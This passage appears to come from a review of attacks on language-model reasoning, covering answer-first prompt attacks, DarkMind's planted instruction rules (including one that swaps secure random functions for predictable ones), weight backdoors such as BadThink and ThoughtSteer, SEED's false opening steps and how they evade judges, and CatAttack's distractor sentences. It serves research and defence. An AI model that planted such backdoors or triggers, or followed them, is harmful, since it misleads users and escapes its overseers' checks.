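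An attacker needs to change the instruction to carry out UPA. For MPA, the attacker can put the false answer in the instruction or, where the supplier still allows prefill, at the start of the reply. Neither has a trigger, so the change affects every question that passes through the altered prompt. A developer can also make the same change as UPA by accident, by asking for the answer on the first line so that a program can read it easily.

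Reasoning models should be much less vulnerable to UPA. An instruction to answer first controls the order of the visible reply, but the model has usually finished a hidden chain of thought before that reply begins. The attack would still apply to ordinary chat models and to reasoning models with reasoning switched off. MPA could remain more effective against reasoning models, because the false answer is in the prompt before the hidden reasoning starts. Whether it does any damage depends on how often the model checks that answer.

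Both versions leave visible signs. The reply gives its answer before its working, which a user who expected the opposite order might notice. Under MPA, anyone who can read the prompt can also find the false answer. Neither version fits neatly into existing categories. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) groups preemptive answers with BadChain as "reasoning hijacking" and describes them as injecting a false premise, which is true of MPA, but UPA contains no premise. *Rethinking Reasoning* lists both versions as backdoors, although neither needs a trigger in the question.

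### A trigger in the model's own working

DarkMind does not need access to the user's question, which is BadChain's most demanding requirement. The attacker publishes a customised model with its own instructions on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which hosts more than 3 million such models according to *DarkMind*. The attacker writes the instructions once, needs no access to the model's weights or training data, and never sees a conversation.

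Whether the planted rule takes effect depends on what the model writes while it reasons. In one version, the instructions tell the model to raise the first number by one whenever it adds. The bookmark problem needs multiplication, subtraction and division but no addition, so the model answers it correctly. On a problem that requires 25 + 17, the model gets 43 instead of 42 and carries the error into any later steps. The user can't identify the trigger from the question, because it may depend on how the model solves the problem. For example, the model will get the wrong total for three £4 sandwiches if it writes 4 + 4 + 4, but not if it writes 3 × 4. For the same reason, the attacker can't be sure when the attack will take effect.

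In other versions, the model solves the problem normally, then checks its own steps for a particular trigger word or letter and changes the answer if it finds one. When the researchers removed this check in a test on GPT-4o, the number of times the model acted without a trigger rose from 13 to 44.

*DarkMind* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 on eight sets of questions. When the rule was to swap one arithmetic operator for another, o1 got 100% of the triggered GSM8K questions wrong, GPT-4o 94.5% and GPT-3.5 74.5%. On a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, a common-word trigger produced the target answer in 68.5% of triggered cases on o1 and 16.7% on GPT-3.5. *DarkMind* and *BadChain* both conclude that better reasoners are more vulnerable. This is plausible because both attacks require the model to follow an extra rule accurately, which weaker models often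 fail to do. But o1 dates from 2024, and models that check their work more thoroughly might notice that the rule is absurd.

Some of the figures for weaker models are hard to interpret. For the arithmetic rules, any wrong answer on a triggered question counts as a successful attack. Llama 3 got about 78% of the MATH questions wrong with no attack, so its ordinary errors should have produced a success rate higher than the 50.4% reported for the operator rule on that set.

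The model should behave normally when the trigger is absent, and *DarkMind* describes the loss of accuracy on arithmetic as negligible. That is true of GPT-4o, whose accuracy on GSM8K went from 93.9% to 93.0% with the operator rule. But Llama 3 fell from 65.3% to 49.2% on the same questions, and from 69.0% to 31.9% on the last-letter task with a single-letter trigger. Anyone who compared the customised Llama 3 with the original would see that something was wrong.

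An attacker can make such a comparison less likely by controlling the user's first impression. Customised models usually offer a few sample questions to start a conversation, and the researchers wrote a program to choose questions that don't set off the trigger. When the questions were chosen at random, 23% led to reasoning that contained the trigger, compared with 4% when the program chose them.

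The defences against BadChain don't apply, because there are no worked examples to shuffle. The attacked model wrote out its checks for the trigger, which made its text noticeably different, and the researchers saw this as a promising sign. But when they told the model not to print the checks, the difference almost disappeared, and the success rate fell only from 67.2% to 64.5%.

It is better to check the instructions themselves. They are written in ordinary language, and a rule that changes how addition works has no innocent purpose in a maths tutor. The user normally can't read the instructions, but the platform can. The researchers report that DarkMind got past a platform's safeguards, although they didn't release the model publicly. That suggests the checks were inadequate at the time, but a reviewer who looked for false rules of arithmetic could still find them.

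A rule for programming tasks would be harder to recognise. In one case study, a customised GPT-4o wrote functions that generate verification codes. When its reasoning contained a word such as "bank" or "secure", the model replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one and left the rest of the code unchanged. The program still ran, so an ordinary test of its output would not have caught the change.

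### Triggers trained into the weights

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so replacing the prompt doesn't remove it as it would remove instructions. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the backdoor, even if they write every prompt themselves.

BadThink plants such a backdoor to make reasoning longer, without changing the answer. The attacker controls part of the data that someone uses to fine-tune a model, but not the training procedure. *BadThink* suggests two ways this could happen: the attacker poisons a public dataset, or works at a company that fine-tunes models for others. The trigger is a request to check the work carefully, phrased in unusually formal language so that few people will type it by chance. Let a be the clean model's answer, R the poisoned model's reasoning without the trigger, and a′ and R′ the answer and reasoning with it. The attacker tries to

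> maximise the average of 1(a′ = a) × |R′| ÷ |R|

where |R| is the number of tokens in R, and 1(a′ = a) equals 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes. Longer reasoning therefore earns the attacker nothing on a question where the answer changes.

To build a poisoned training example, the attacker adds the trigger to a question, keeps the correct answer, and places a very long passage before the original reasoning. The passage must sound relevant but add no steps toward the answer. Another language model writes many candidate passages and scores them for fluency and similarity to normal reasoning. The best ones serve as examples for the next round. The researchers required passages of at least 20,000 words in one set of tests and 40,000 in another.

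They tested six open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and poisoned between 10% and 40% of the training examples. The length of the reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, grew more than 17-fold. They counted an attempt as successful if the reasoning was more than twice its usual length, and in nearly all settings every attempt succeeded. Without the trigger, a poisoned model is meant to give the same answers as a clean one.

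Even the lowest of those shares would be hard for an outsider to reach by slipping a few files into a large public dataset, though easier for an insider at a fine-tuning company. The attack also needs someone to enter the trigger. A paying customer has no reason to, but a visitor to a free chatbot might do it to run up the operator's bill. Checking the answers would not reveal the attack, but a 17-fold increase in tokens would appear in the operator's usage records, and a limit on reasoning length would cap the cost.

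*BadReasoner* (2025) gives the attacker finer control over the length. To create training examples, a language model takes a problem and its correct solution and adds an exact number of steps, such as a second check or an alternative method, while keeping the final answer correct. Training on these examples links a trigger to a chosen amount of unnecessary checking, and *Rethinking Reasoning* describes the triggers as tunable. A modest setting could raise costs without causing a spike that an operator would investigate. Both attacks need influence over training, whereas *OverThink* (2025) slows models without a backdoor.

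A trigger can also make a model skip its reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes an attack called Breaking of Thought, which uses poisoned training data to teach this behavior. When the trigger appears, the model answers faster but less reliably. A monitor has no faulty chain of thought to examine, although the missing reasoning might itself be a warning. The survey adds that this training also harms the model's general reasoning, so users may notice a decline even if the trigger never appears.

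Some experimental models reason by passing vectors, which are long lists of numbers, from one internal step to the next, and produce text only for the answer. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) attacked two such designs, COCONUT and SimCoT, with a backdoor called ThoughtSteer. On models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and accuracy without the trigger stayed close to normal. It also succeeded in 94–100% of attempts on other question sets without retraining.

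The backdoor got past all five active defences in the study and survived 25 further rounds of training on clean data. Someone who downloads such a model can't assume that adapting it to a new task will remove the backdoor. The attacker presumably needs access to the weights or the training process to plant it.

ThoughtSteer leaves evidence inside the model. The trigger pulls the internal vectors into a tight cluster, and a linear probe can separate triggered cases from clean ones with a score of at least 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Parekh argues that any effective backdoor of this kind must leave such a signature. However, individual vectors still contain the correct answer while the model gives the wrong one, because the wrong answer comes from the sequence of vectors as a whole. A monitor that checks each vector separately for the correct answer would therefore find nothing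 unusual. For now this is a problem for small research models, because commercial reasoning models still write their reasoning in words, even when suppliers hide it.

### How much a narrow setting limits an attack

Each of these attacks fails outside its setting. *Rethinking Reasoning* lists this among the main weaknesses of reasoning backdoors. These backdoors often require access to model weights or training data that commercial suppliers don't give, and they transfer poorly to other models, datasets and tasks. The table shows what each attack requires and what a user would see without the trigger.

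| Attack | Setting it needs | What the attacker must control | Behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | A prompt with several worked examples | The examples and the question | Usually near normal, but GPT-3.5 lost up to 17 points on MATH |
| UPA and MPA | A model that answers before it reasons | The instruction or, for MPA, the start of the reply | No trigger; every question is affected |
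| DarkMind | A customised model | Its instructions | Near normal on strong models, clearly worse on Llama 3 |
| BadThink and BadReasoner | A fine-tuned reasoning model | Part of the training data | Meant to be normal |
| ThoughtSteer | A model that reasons in vectors | Presumably its weights or training | Near normal |

The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one setting that many people use. Suppose an attack works on 90% of prompts that contain a certain set of worked examples, and 2% of all the prompts a model receives contain them. A test on random prompts would find a success rate of 1.8%. But if a company copied the examples into its template for reading invoices, every request would contain them and the attack would work on 90% of those requests, so the average is a poor measure of that company's risk.

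Many users often depend on the same prompt or model. Developers share prompt templates, and one system prompt can serve everyone who uses a product. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes system prompt poisoning, which extends BadChain's idea by corrupting the developer's own prompt instead of a single user's message, so the effect persists across conversations. Similarly, developers can download the same poisoned model and build it into many unrelated products.

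The reply is more convincing for weights than for prompts. When thousands of people share a template, one careful reader can check it for all of them, and an instruction to multiply answers by 2.1 is easy to spot. Someone who downloads a model has no comparable text to read. They can test the model on their own questions, but a model with a well-made backdoor will pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

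## Errors planted in the model's own working

An attacker who can write the first lines of a model's solution can disrupt its reasoning without worked examples, a trigger or any influence over training. Peng and colleagues built an attack called SEED (Stepwise rEasoning Error Disruption) on this idea. In the abstract of the published version (July 2025), they criticise earlier attacks on reasoning for working only in specific settings or being too easy to notice, and they present SEED as a remedy for both. Their results support the claim about stealth better than the claim that SEED succeeds more often than other attacks.

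### A platform that writes the opening steps

The attacker is a malicious platform that passes the user's question to a model through an API. The platform could alter any part of the request, but Peng and colleagues found drawbacks to changing most parts. Changes to the instruction tend to leave signs in the reply, a user could discover a changed question by asking the model to repeat it, and a zero-shot prompt has no worked examples to change. SEED therefore leaves the instruction I, the examples D and the problem p unchanged, and adds false steps after the problem.

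If R_att stands for the false steps, the model receives I, D, p and R_att, and writes the remaining steps R′ and an answer a′. The platform then shows the user R_att and R′ joined together, as if the model had written all of it. The attacker's problem is:

> choose R_att to maximise P(a′ | I, D, p, R_att), subject to a′ ≠ a and diff(R, [R_att, R′]) ≤ δ

Here a and R are the answer and the reasoning the model would have produced without the attack. The limit δ applies to the joined text because that is what the user reads. Peng and colleagues simplify the constraint by assuming that each step depends on the one before it, so that the difference in the whole solution is proportional to the difference in its opening. The attacker then only has to keep R_att close to the first steps of R. The researchers don't calculate diff or set a value for δ. Instead, they word the false steps carefully and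 then test whether a judge notices anything.

The platform supplies a fraction σ = T_att ÷ T of the solution, where T_att is the number of false steps and T is the total number of steps. The main experiments used σ = 0.6, so the platform would write three steps of a five-step solution and the model would write two.

### Altering one step or borrowing from another problem

Both versions of SEED use a second language model to write the false steps. SEED-S alters a single step, while SEED-P takes its steps from the solution to a similar problem.

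In the bookmark problem, a library buys 18 boxes of 20 bookmarks, keeps 24 and shares the rest equally among 8 schools, so each school gets 42. Suppose the platform supplies the first two of the three steps. Under SEED-S, the platform leaves 18 × 20 = 360 unchanged but gives the result of 360 − 24 as 328 instead of 336. The model then continues with 328 ÷ 8 = 41.

Under SEED-P, the assistant solves the real problem, then invents and solves a similar one with a different answer, for example with 16 boxes instead of 18. The platform places the first two steps of the second solution, 16 × 20 = 320 and 320 − 24 = 296, under the original question, and the model continues with 296 ÷ 8 = 37. All three lines are correct arithmetic, so checking them with a calculator would not reveal the attack, though it would catch an error such as 360 − 24 = 328. A reader can find the error only by comparing the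 working with the question, which still gives 18 boxes. Because the question is unchanged, this is a reasoning attack and not data tampering.

SEED-P also puts the false answer, 37, before the false steps. Peng and colleagues took this idea from MPA. In their formula, the text shown to the user includes the steps but not this answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the assistant picks an option other than its own answer and writes a problem to which that option is the answer. If the assistant's own answer is wrong, the option it picks might be the correct one, which would defeat the attack. If the assistant answers correctly with probability P and there are K options, the chance of this is (1 − P) ÷ (K − 1). An assistant that is right 80% of the time on five-option questions would pick the correct option in 0.2 ÷ 4, or 5%, of cases, so the attack would rarely fail this way even with a mediocre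 assistant.

Peng and colleagues also tested SEED-P without the false answer, and without the stage in which the assistant first solves the real problem. Both parts contributed to its success. Solving the real problem first mattered most on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where a model tends to correct itself if the reasoning leads to an answer that isn't among the options.

### Success on four models

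The experiments used 500 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K and MATH have open-ended questions, and the MATH questions used were all algebra, from the three easiest of five levels. MATHQA has multiple-choice maths problems, and CSQA has multiple-choice common-sense questions. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All four are chat models, not reasoning models. The table shows the attack success rates in the zero-shot tests, with SEED-S first and SEED-P second.

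| Target | MATH | GSM8K | MATHQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.0% / 51.4% | 27.5% / 42.5% | 33.3% / 51.8% | 22.3% / 62.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28.6% / 44.7% | 23.7% / 41.8% | 5.5% / 34.6% | 10.1% / 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% / 72.2% | 67.2% / 80.4% | 67.0% / 75.9% | 25.1% / 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% / 28.6% | 17.2% / 19.1% | 37.2% / 45.0% | 8.1% / 60.5% |

Results were similar with few-shot prompts, where SEED-P succeeded in 22.9% to 81.0% of cases, so the attack works both with and without worked examples.

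Qwen's MATHQA figures cannot be right. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 34.6% under SEED-P, so at least 60% of the originally correct answers became wrong, yet the reported success rate is also 34.6%. Some other success rates are a few points too low for the accuracies reported with them.

GPT-4o resisted both versions fairly well on GSM8K, but SEED-P misled it on most of the common-sense questions it had answered correctly. A likely reason is that common-sense questions give the model nothing to recalculate. A false step in arithmetic breaks the rules of arithmetic, whereas a paragraph arguing for the wrong option may contain only true statements. Peng and colleagues print one solution to a question about a place where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The solution describes the question as being about a quiet place with public access to books, and chooses "library" from a list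 that also includes a bank.

The tests lack a control in which the platform supplies correct steps, so some of the damage might come from the interruption or from ordinary variation between runs. Peng and colleagues compared questions that each model had originally answered correctly with questions it had got wrong. On zero-shot MATH, SEED-P changed 28.6% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 64.1% of its wrong ones. They conclude that models are more robust on questions they can solve. That fits the data, but a model's wrong answers are probably also less stable, so many might have changed without an attack.

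### The length of the false opening, the assistant and self-review

The attack generally worked well when the platform wrote about half of the solution (σ between 0.4 and 0.6). Below that range, the model did most of the reasoning itself and success dropped sharply. Above it, success also fell in some cases, most clearly for GPT-4o and Qwen on MATH. Peng and colleagues suspect that a model with little left to solve reviews the existing steps more closely and so finds the inconsistency.

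SEED-P needs no output from the target model, so any capable model can act as the assistant that writes the false steps. Peng and colleagues tried different pairs of assistant and target on MATH and CSQA. GPT-4o was the most effective assistant against nearly every target, especially on CSQA, and GPT-4o and Qwen were the hardest targets to mislead. The method therefore transfers between models, but the assistant has to write new steps for each question, unlike a fixed phrase that an attacker could add to any input.

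As a defence, Peng and colleagues added a request to "review your reasoning steps before providing final answer", but it hardly helped. SEED-P's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 28.6% to 27.6% on MATH and from 60.5% to 56.8% on CSQA. The largest improvement was 8 percentage points, for Mistral on GSM8K. A malicious platform could also delete the request.

### Is SEED better than the answer-first attacks?

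Peng and colleagues report that SEED-P usually succeeds more often than UPA and MPA, and that judges notice it much less often. But these two findings come from different versions of the attack. To compare success rates, they gave SEED-P the same kind of altered instruction as UPA and MPA. They measured the low detection rates on the covert version, which leaves the instruction unchanged. The table compares the figures for GPT-4o on MATH. GPT-4o was also the judge.

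| Attack | Altered instruction? | Success, zero-shot | Flagged, all zero-shot solutions | Flagged, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA | Yes | 24.9% | 43.9% | 85.8% |
| MPA | Yes | 30.7% | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| SEED-P, altered instruction | Yes | 32.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SEED-P, covert | No | 28.6% | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| SEED-S | No | 21.5% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

With the altered instruction, SEED-P had the highest success rate of the three in 28 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type. The covert version beat MPA in all 8 CSQA combinations, often by a wide margin, but was generally less effective than MPA on maths problems, beating it in only 2 of 24 combinations. Correcting the faulty Qwen figure would probably raise that to 3.

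SEED is still the better attack for someone who wants to stay hidden. On zero-shot MATH, MPA made 30.7% of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, but the judge flagged about three-quarters of those successes, which leaves roughly 7.5% both wrong and unflagged. The same calculation gives 24% for covert SEED-P and 21% for SEED-S. These figures are rough because Peng and colleagues don't state whether the detection rates for successful attacks come from zero-shot or few-shot prompts, but the type of prompt wouldn't explain a gap this large.

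The overall detection rate makes an attack look harder to detect than it is because it includes failed attempts. In these, the model ignores the false steps and solves the problem correctly, so the judge has less to notice. In the table, covert SEED-P's detection rate nearly triples when failed attempts are excluded.

### The human judges

Peng and colleagues also asked 20 doctoral students in computer science to judge solutions. For each of two datasets, MATH and CSQA, each student saw 10 solutions from each of the five attacks and 10 from an unattacked model. On MATH, the students flagged as suspicious 97% of BadChain's solutions, 44% of MPA's, 36% of UPA's, 20% of SEED-P's and 17% of SEED-S's. They also flagged 9% of the unattacked model's solutions, about half the rate for SEED-P and SEED-S. The results for CSQA were within a few points of these.

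The students had at most 10 seconds for each solution and were asked to judge its coherence without doing any calculations. The sample form also shows the solutions without the questions, so nobody could have noticed that the bookmark solution used 16 boxes instead of 18. The solution makes perfect sense for a different question. Unlike the students, a real user knows what the question was. SEED does well on these tests, which measure how normal a solution looks at a glance.

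Stealth also depends on the target model. The same GPT-4o judge flagged 38.2% of SEED-P's zero-shot MATH solutions when Mistral wrote the continuation, but only 5.2% when GPT-4o did. Peng and colleagues report detection rates of at least 99.4% for BadChain on zero-shot prompts, which is puzzling because they also say that BadChain works only with worked examples.

The complaint that earlier attacks depend on a particular setting also applies to SEED. It works on many kinds of question and prompt, but the attacker must be able to write the start of the solution, which many suppliers restrict. A dishonest platform also seems to have little reason to use SEED-P, which already requires an assistant to write a complete solution to the altered problem, ending in a false answer. The platform could show the user that solution without contacting the target model. Using the target model might match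 the expected style better and would leave real requests in the supplier's records, but neither advantage seems large. SEED is more useful as evidence about how models treat a bad start to a solution than as a method for a dishonest platform.

### Planted mistakes before SEED

Lanham, Chen and colleagues had planted mistakes in this way earlier, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), but their aim was to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer or merely accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway. In one test, "Adding Mistakes", a second model rewrites a single sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model continues the reasoning from that sentence and then answers. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning.

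In one question, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct working is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They estimated that at least 80% of the generated mistakes were plausible. The share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake, was about 52% on AQuA (algebra word problems), 31% on LogiQA (logic questions), and between 7% and 23% on the other six sets.

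Planted mistakes changed the model's answer most often on the tasks it found hardest without written steps. Its accuracy on AQuA was 28% without a chain of thought and 43% with one. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 96% either way, and planted mistakes changed only 7% of the answers. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can't solve a problem directly has to rely more on its working. They also found that larger and more capable models generally relied less on their written reasoning. This protects a model from planted errors, but a person who reads the reasoning then learns less about how the model reached its answer.

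Peng and colleagues included "Adding Mistakes" in their experiments because it closely resembles SEED-S. They report that SEED-S generally succeeds more often, and suggest that the older method's separate request for a final answer may help the model detect inconsistencies. Their preprint isn't good evidence for this comparison, because it seems to contain a copying error. Both rows for "Adding Mistakes" on Mistral are identical to the zero-shot results for SEED-S on Llama3. The zero-shot row for "Adding Mistakes" on GPT-4o has the same four accuracies, but different success rates. If the Mistral rows were correct, planting mistakes would have raised Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on MATH from 33.9% to 40.6%.

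Without those three rows and the faulty Qwen figures, 19 comparisons remain. SEED-S has the higher success rate in 13 of them and "Adding Mistakes" in 6, but the difference is never more than 7 percentage points, so the two methods are about equally effective. The error doesn't affect the results for SEED-P, which is much more effective than either.

### Arithmetic slips in front of newer models

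In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on GSM8K problems with part of the solution already written. For each of five kinds of corruption, they chose 100 problems and gave each model both a correct and a corrupted opening. The correct openings serve as a control, which the SEED experiments lack. The table shows how many problems several of the models solved with each opening when the corruption was a false result in one equation.

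| Model | Correct opening | Opening with a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT 4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The small models mostly carried the error forward. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half. The planted opening gave the total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT 4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. Another problem contained a cruder mistake, 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash described the 89 as a typo, recalculated 33 and reached the right answer. Mistral Large also corrected the 89, but its reply didn't identify the wrong number and included only a general statement that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes.

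GPT 5.2's drop is small but probably real. It failed only one problem with the correct opening, so at most one problem can have changed from wrong to right. A sign test, which compares the number of problems that changed in each direction, gives a 2% to 4% probability of a split this uneven occurring by chance. Aravindan and Kejriwal's significance markings are a poor guide, because they leave both this drop and Llama's 35-point drop unmarked.

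The other corruptions did less harm on average. When the opening switched units halfway through, for example from minutes to seconds, accuracy fell by about 9 points overall, by 20 for GPT 4o-mini and by 8 for GPT 5.2. The switch left the quantities correct, and some questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so part of this drop may come from strict marking. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered accuracy by about 3 points, missing steps by about 2, and irrelevant additions by less than 1.

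The false attribution sometimes caused a different error from the one planted. One problem involved a person who does 30 squats and adds 5 each day. The opening reached the correct total of 45, then stated that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem rather than adopting the false equation. It decided that the daily increase itself must grow by 5, and answered 60. A defence that looks only for the planted number in the answer would miss this kind of error.

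Larger model size helped most against false arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with the corrupted opening by its accuracy with the correct one. In their fitted trend, this ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The rise was 0.065 for unit changes and 0.03 or less for the other corruptions, partly because those did little harm to begin with. The sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are outside estimates, so the exact slopes deserve little weight.

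These results suggest that an attack like SEED-S would fail far more often against recent large models than against the ones Peng and colleagues tested. But the study used a program to insert the false results, and many were absurd, such as 9 × 4 = 15. An attacker would choose a more believable number. The study also does not include openings borrowed from a different problem, which made SEED-P much more effective.

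### Spotting bad reasoning without recovering from it

Open reasoning models have had trouble with reasoning they did not write themselves. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, used prefill to insert text into a model's thinking, and left the thinking section open so that the model could change course. They mainly tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The questions covered maths, science and programming.

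The experiments used four kinds of planted text: empty rambling, the solution to an unrelated question, the solution to a slightly different question, and a wrong solution to the right question. The third kind is close to what SEED-P supplies. In the paper's example, the correct answer is the value of a polynomial at 8, which is 3/56. The planted text evaluates a similar polynomial at 6 and gives 1/15 as the answer.

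Yang and colleagues first asked the models to judge such texts separately from their own thinking. Most of the models recognised rambling, unrelated solutions and solutions to slightly different questions. They were much worse at recognising a wrong solution to the right question, and did better when they solved such questions from scratch than when they checked someone else's attempt. When the same texts appeared inside the models' own thinking, accuracy fell for every kind of text, by as much as 92% of its original level. Complete solutions and unrelated text of any length reduced accuracy the most. So a model that could recognise bad reasoning didn't necessarily abandon it.

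Larger models were no better at recovering from short unrelated openings, and were sometimes worse. When the researchers planted only the first 10% of a solution to an unrelated question, the smallest of the five models was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures in this test. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated problem. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Longer reasoning may therefore fail to catch planted errors, because a model can check its work repeatedly without returning to the question.

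Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed almost nothing, as in the SEED experiments. Ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again." was more effective. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the planted text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half of what the models achieved without planted text. A defender would also have to know where the planted text ends to add the phrase.

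### A changed digit at the end

Another attack leaves the working correct and changes only its result. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took correct reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and altered digits in the calculated results. They gave the altered text to R1 and four other reasoning models, along with the original question, and introduced it as the model's own previous thinking. Because the text was part of the prompt, the models could still check it in a fresh chain of thought.

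One question asked for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the researchers changed one digit to get 159,973,389,714,262. R1 worked through the multiplication again and got each partial sum right. On the last line it added 159,973,350,017,180 and 38,697,082, which sum to the correct product, but it wrote the altered number. A reader who skimmed the steps would find them convincing, and would have to redo that addition to find the mistake.

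Cui and colleagues score each case as

> r = D_T ÷ (2D_T − D_CPT)

where D_T is the number of altered digits and D_CPT is the number of those that the model copied. A score of 0.5 therefore means complete resistance, and 1 means that the model copied every altered digit. With one altered digit, each case scores either 0.5 or 1, and an average of r means that the model gave in on a share of 2r − 1 of the questions. On word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, so they gave in every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, or about a third of the time, and o3-mini averaged 0.50, so it never did.

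The word-problem test had only six questions, and R1 stopped without giving an answer on three of them. The researchers traced these stops to having R1's earlier reasoning in the prompt. Sending R1 its own unaltered reasoning could have the same effect, so an attacker who only wanted to prevent an answer would not need to plant an error.

R1's reasoning times suggest that it accepted the supplied result after only a superficial check. A model that checks a supplied solution properly should take longer than one that starts from scratch, because it has to solve the problem and then compare the results. On the three word problems that R1 answered, it originally took between 74 and 150 seconds, but it took less than 20 with the altered reasoning in front of it. On the same questions, o3-mini took longer than before and resisted the false results.

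Warnings protected the models inconsistently. Telling R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong and that it should start again lowered its average on word problems only from 1.00 to 0.83, and Kimi and Doubao still gave in every time. Starting R1's reply with a statement that the earlier result was incorrect lowered its average to 0.50. But on multiplication, the same statement raised R1's score above its starting point, because R1 made further errors of its own.

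The models more often recalculated and rejected a false total when several of its digits were wrong or when it was far from the true one. This is another reason to be cautious about the high scores in *Fragile Thoughts*, where a false result could be several times too large or too small. It also helps explain why SEED-P keeps its borrowed problem similar to the real one.

The studies differ too much in their models and errors to show that newer models have solved the problem. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the most capable models treated the opening as someone else's partial solution and corrected it, as Gemini did when it pointed out the typo. Yang and colleagues placed the text inside the model's own thinking, without such a label, and the models tended to continue it even when they could recognise it as useless. They couldn't test o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way because the suppliers' APIs didn't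 let users write into the model's thinking. A model that scores well on labelled partial solutions may therefore still fail to recover from the same error inside its hidden reasoning.

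## Irrelevant sentences, typing errors and decoy problems in the input

Few attackers can write the start of a model's reply, but far more people can change its input, for example by adding a sentence to a question, misspelling a word or putting a puzzle on a web page the model reads. The model then writes all of the reasoning itself, and nothing in the prompt needs to be false.

### When the altered question is still the same question

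A small change in wording can break the condition that the altered question has the same correct answer as the original, a*(q′) = a*(q). In the bookmark problem, the answer is still 42 if an attacker adds that the library opened in 1962, or that a nearby museum has 32 bookmarks of its own. But if the attacker adds that the museum donates its 32 bookmarks to the library, the correct answer becomes 46.

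*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) sorts changes to word problems in a similar way. Distractors add plausible but irrelevant facts without changing the necessary calculation. Rewording a problem also keeps its answer, but changing its numbers requires a new answer key.

Some added sentences are close to being relevant to the problem. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduced CatAttack, which adds apparently unrelated sentences to maths problems. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes 10 months to recover the cost. Her monthly revenue is therefore 25,000 ÷ 10 + 1,500 = $4,000. When the attack added advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625.

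That number is correct if Kim sets aside 20% of her monthly profit and recovers the cost from the other 80%, since 2,500 ÷ 0.8 = 3,125 and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem. Most people would call this a mistake, but it is more understandable than changing an answer because of a fact about cats.

### How CatAttack finds its sentences

CatAttack looks for universal triggers, which are fixed pieces of text that cause errors when added to many different inputs. An attacker can therefore reuse a trigger without knowing the question. Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 maths questions and removed the 382 that DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model, got wrong without an attack.

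For each of the other 1,618 questions, GPT-4o acted as the attacker. It added text before or after the question, then criticised its own revision to check that the meaning had not changed. V3 answered the revised question, and a judge model compared its answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o was given the failed attempt and tried again, up to 20 times.

The researchers used V3 as a proxy for the real target, DeepSeek R1, because R1's long reasoning would have made thousands of attempts slow and expensive. After the search, they gave R1 the questions that had misled V3. They then read the questions that R1 got wrong, to check that each one kept its original meaning, and solved them independently. The table gives the number of questions at each stage. The last two counts are estimates from the rounded percentages that the researchers report.

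| Stage | Questions remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| V3 answers correctly without an attack | 1,618 | 81% |
| The added text makes V3 answer wrongly | 574 | 35% |
| R1 also answers wrongly | 114 | 20% |
| The question has kept its meaning | About 68 | 60% |
| R1's answer really is wrong | About 55 | 80% |

The reported transfer rate from V3 to R1 is 20%, but only about 55 of the 574 questions, or 10%, passed the human checks. GPT-4o had changed the meaning of the question in two-fifths of R1's apparent errors, despite instructions to preserve it. A study without human checks could therefore considerably overstate an attack's success.

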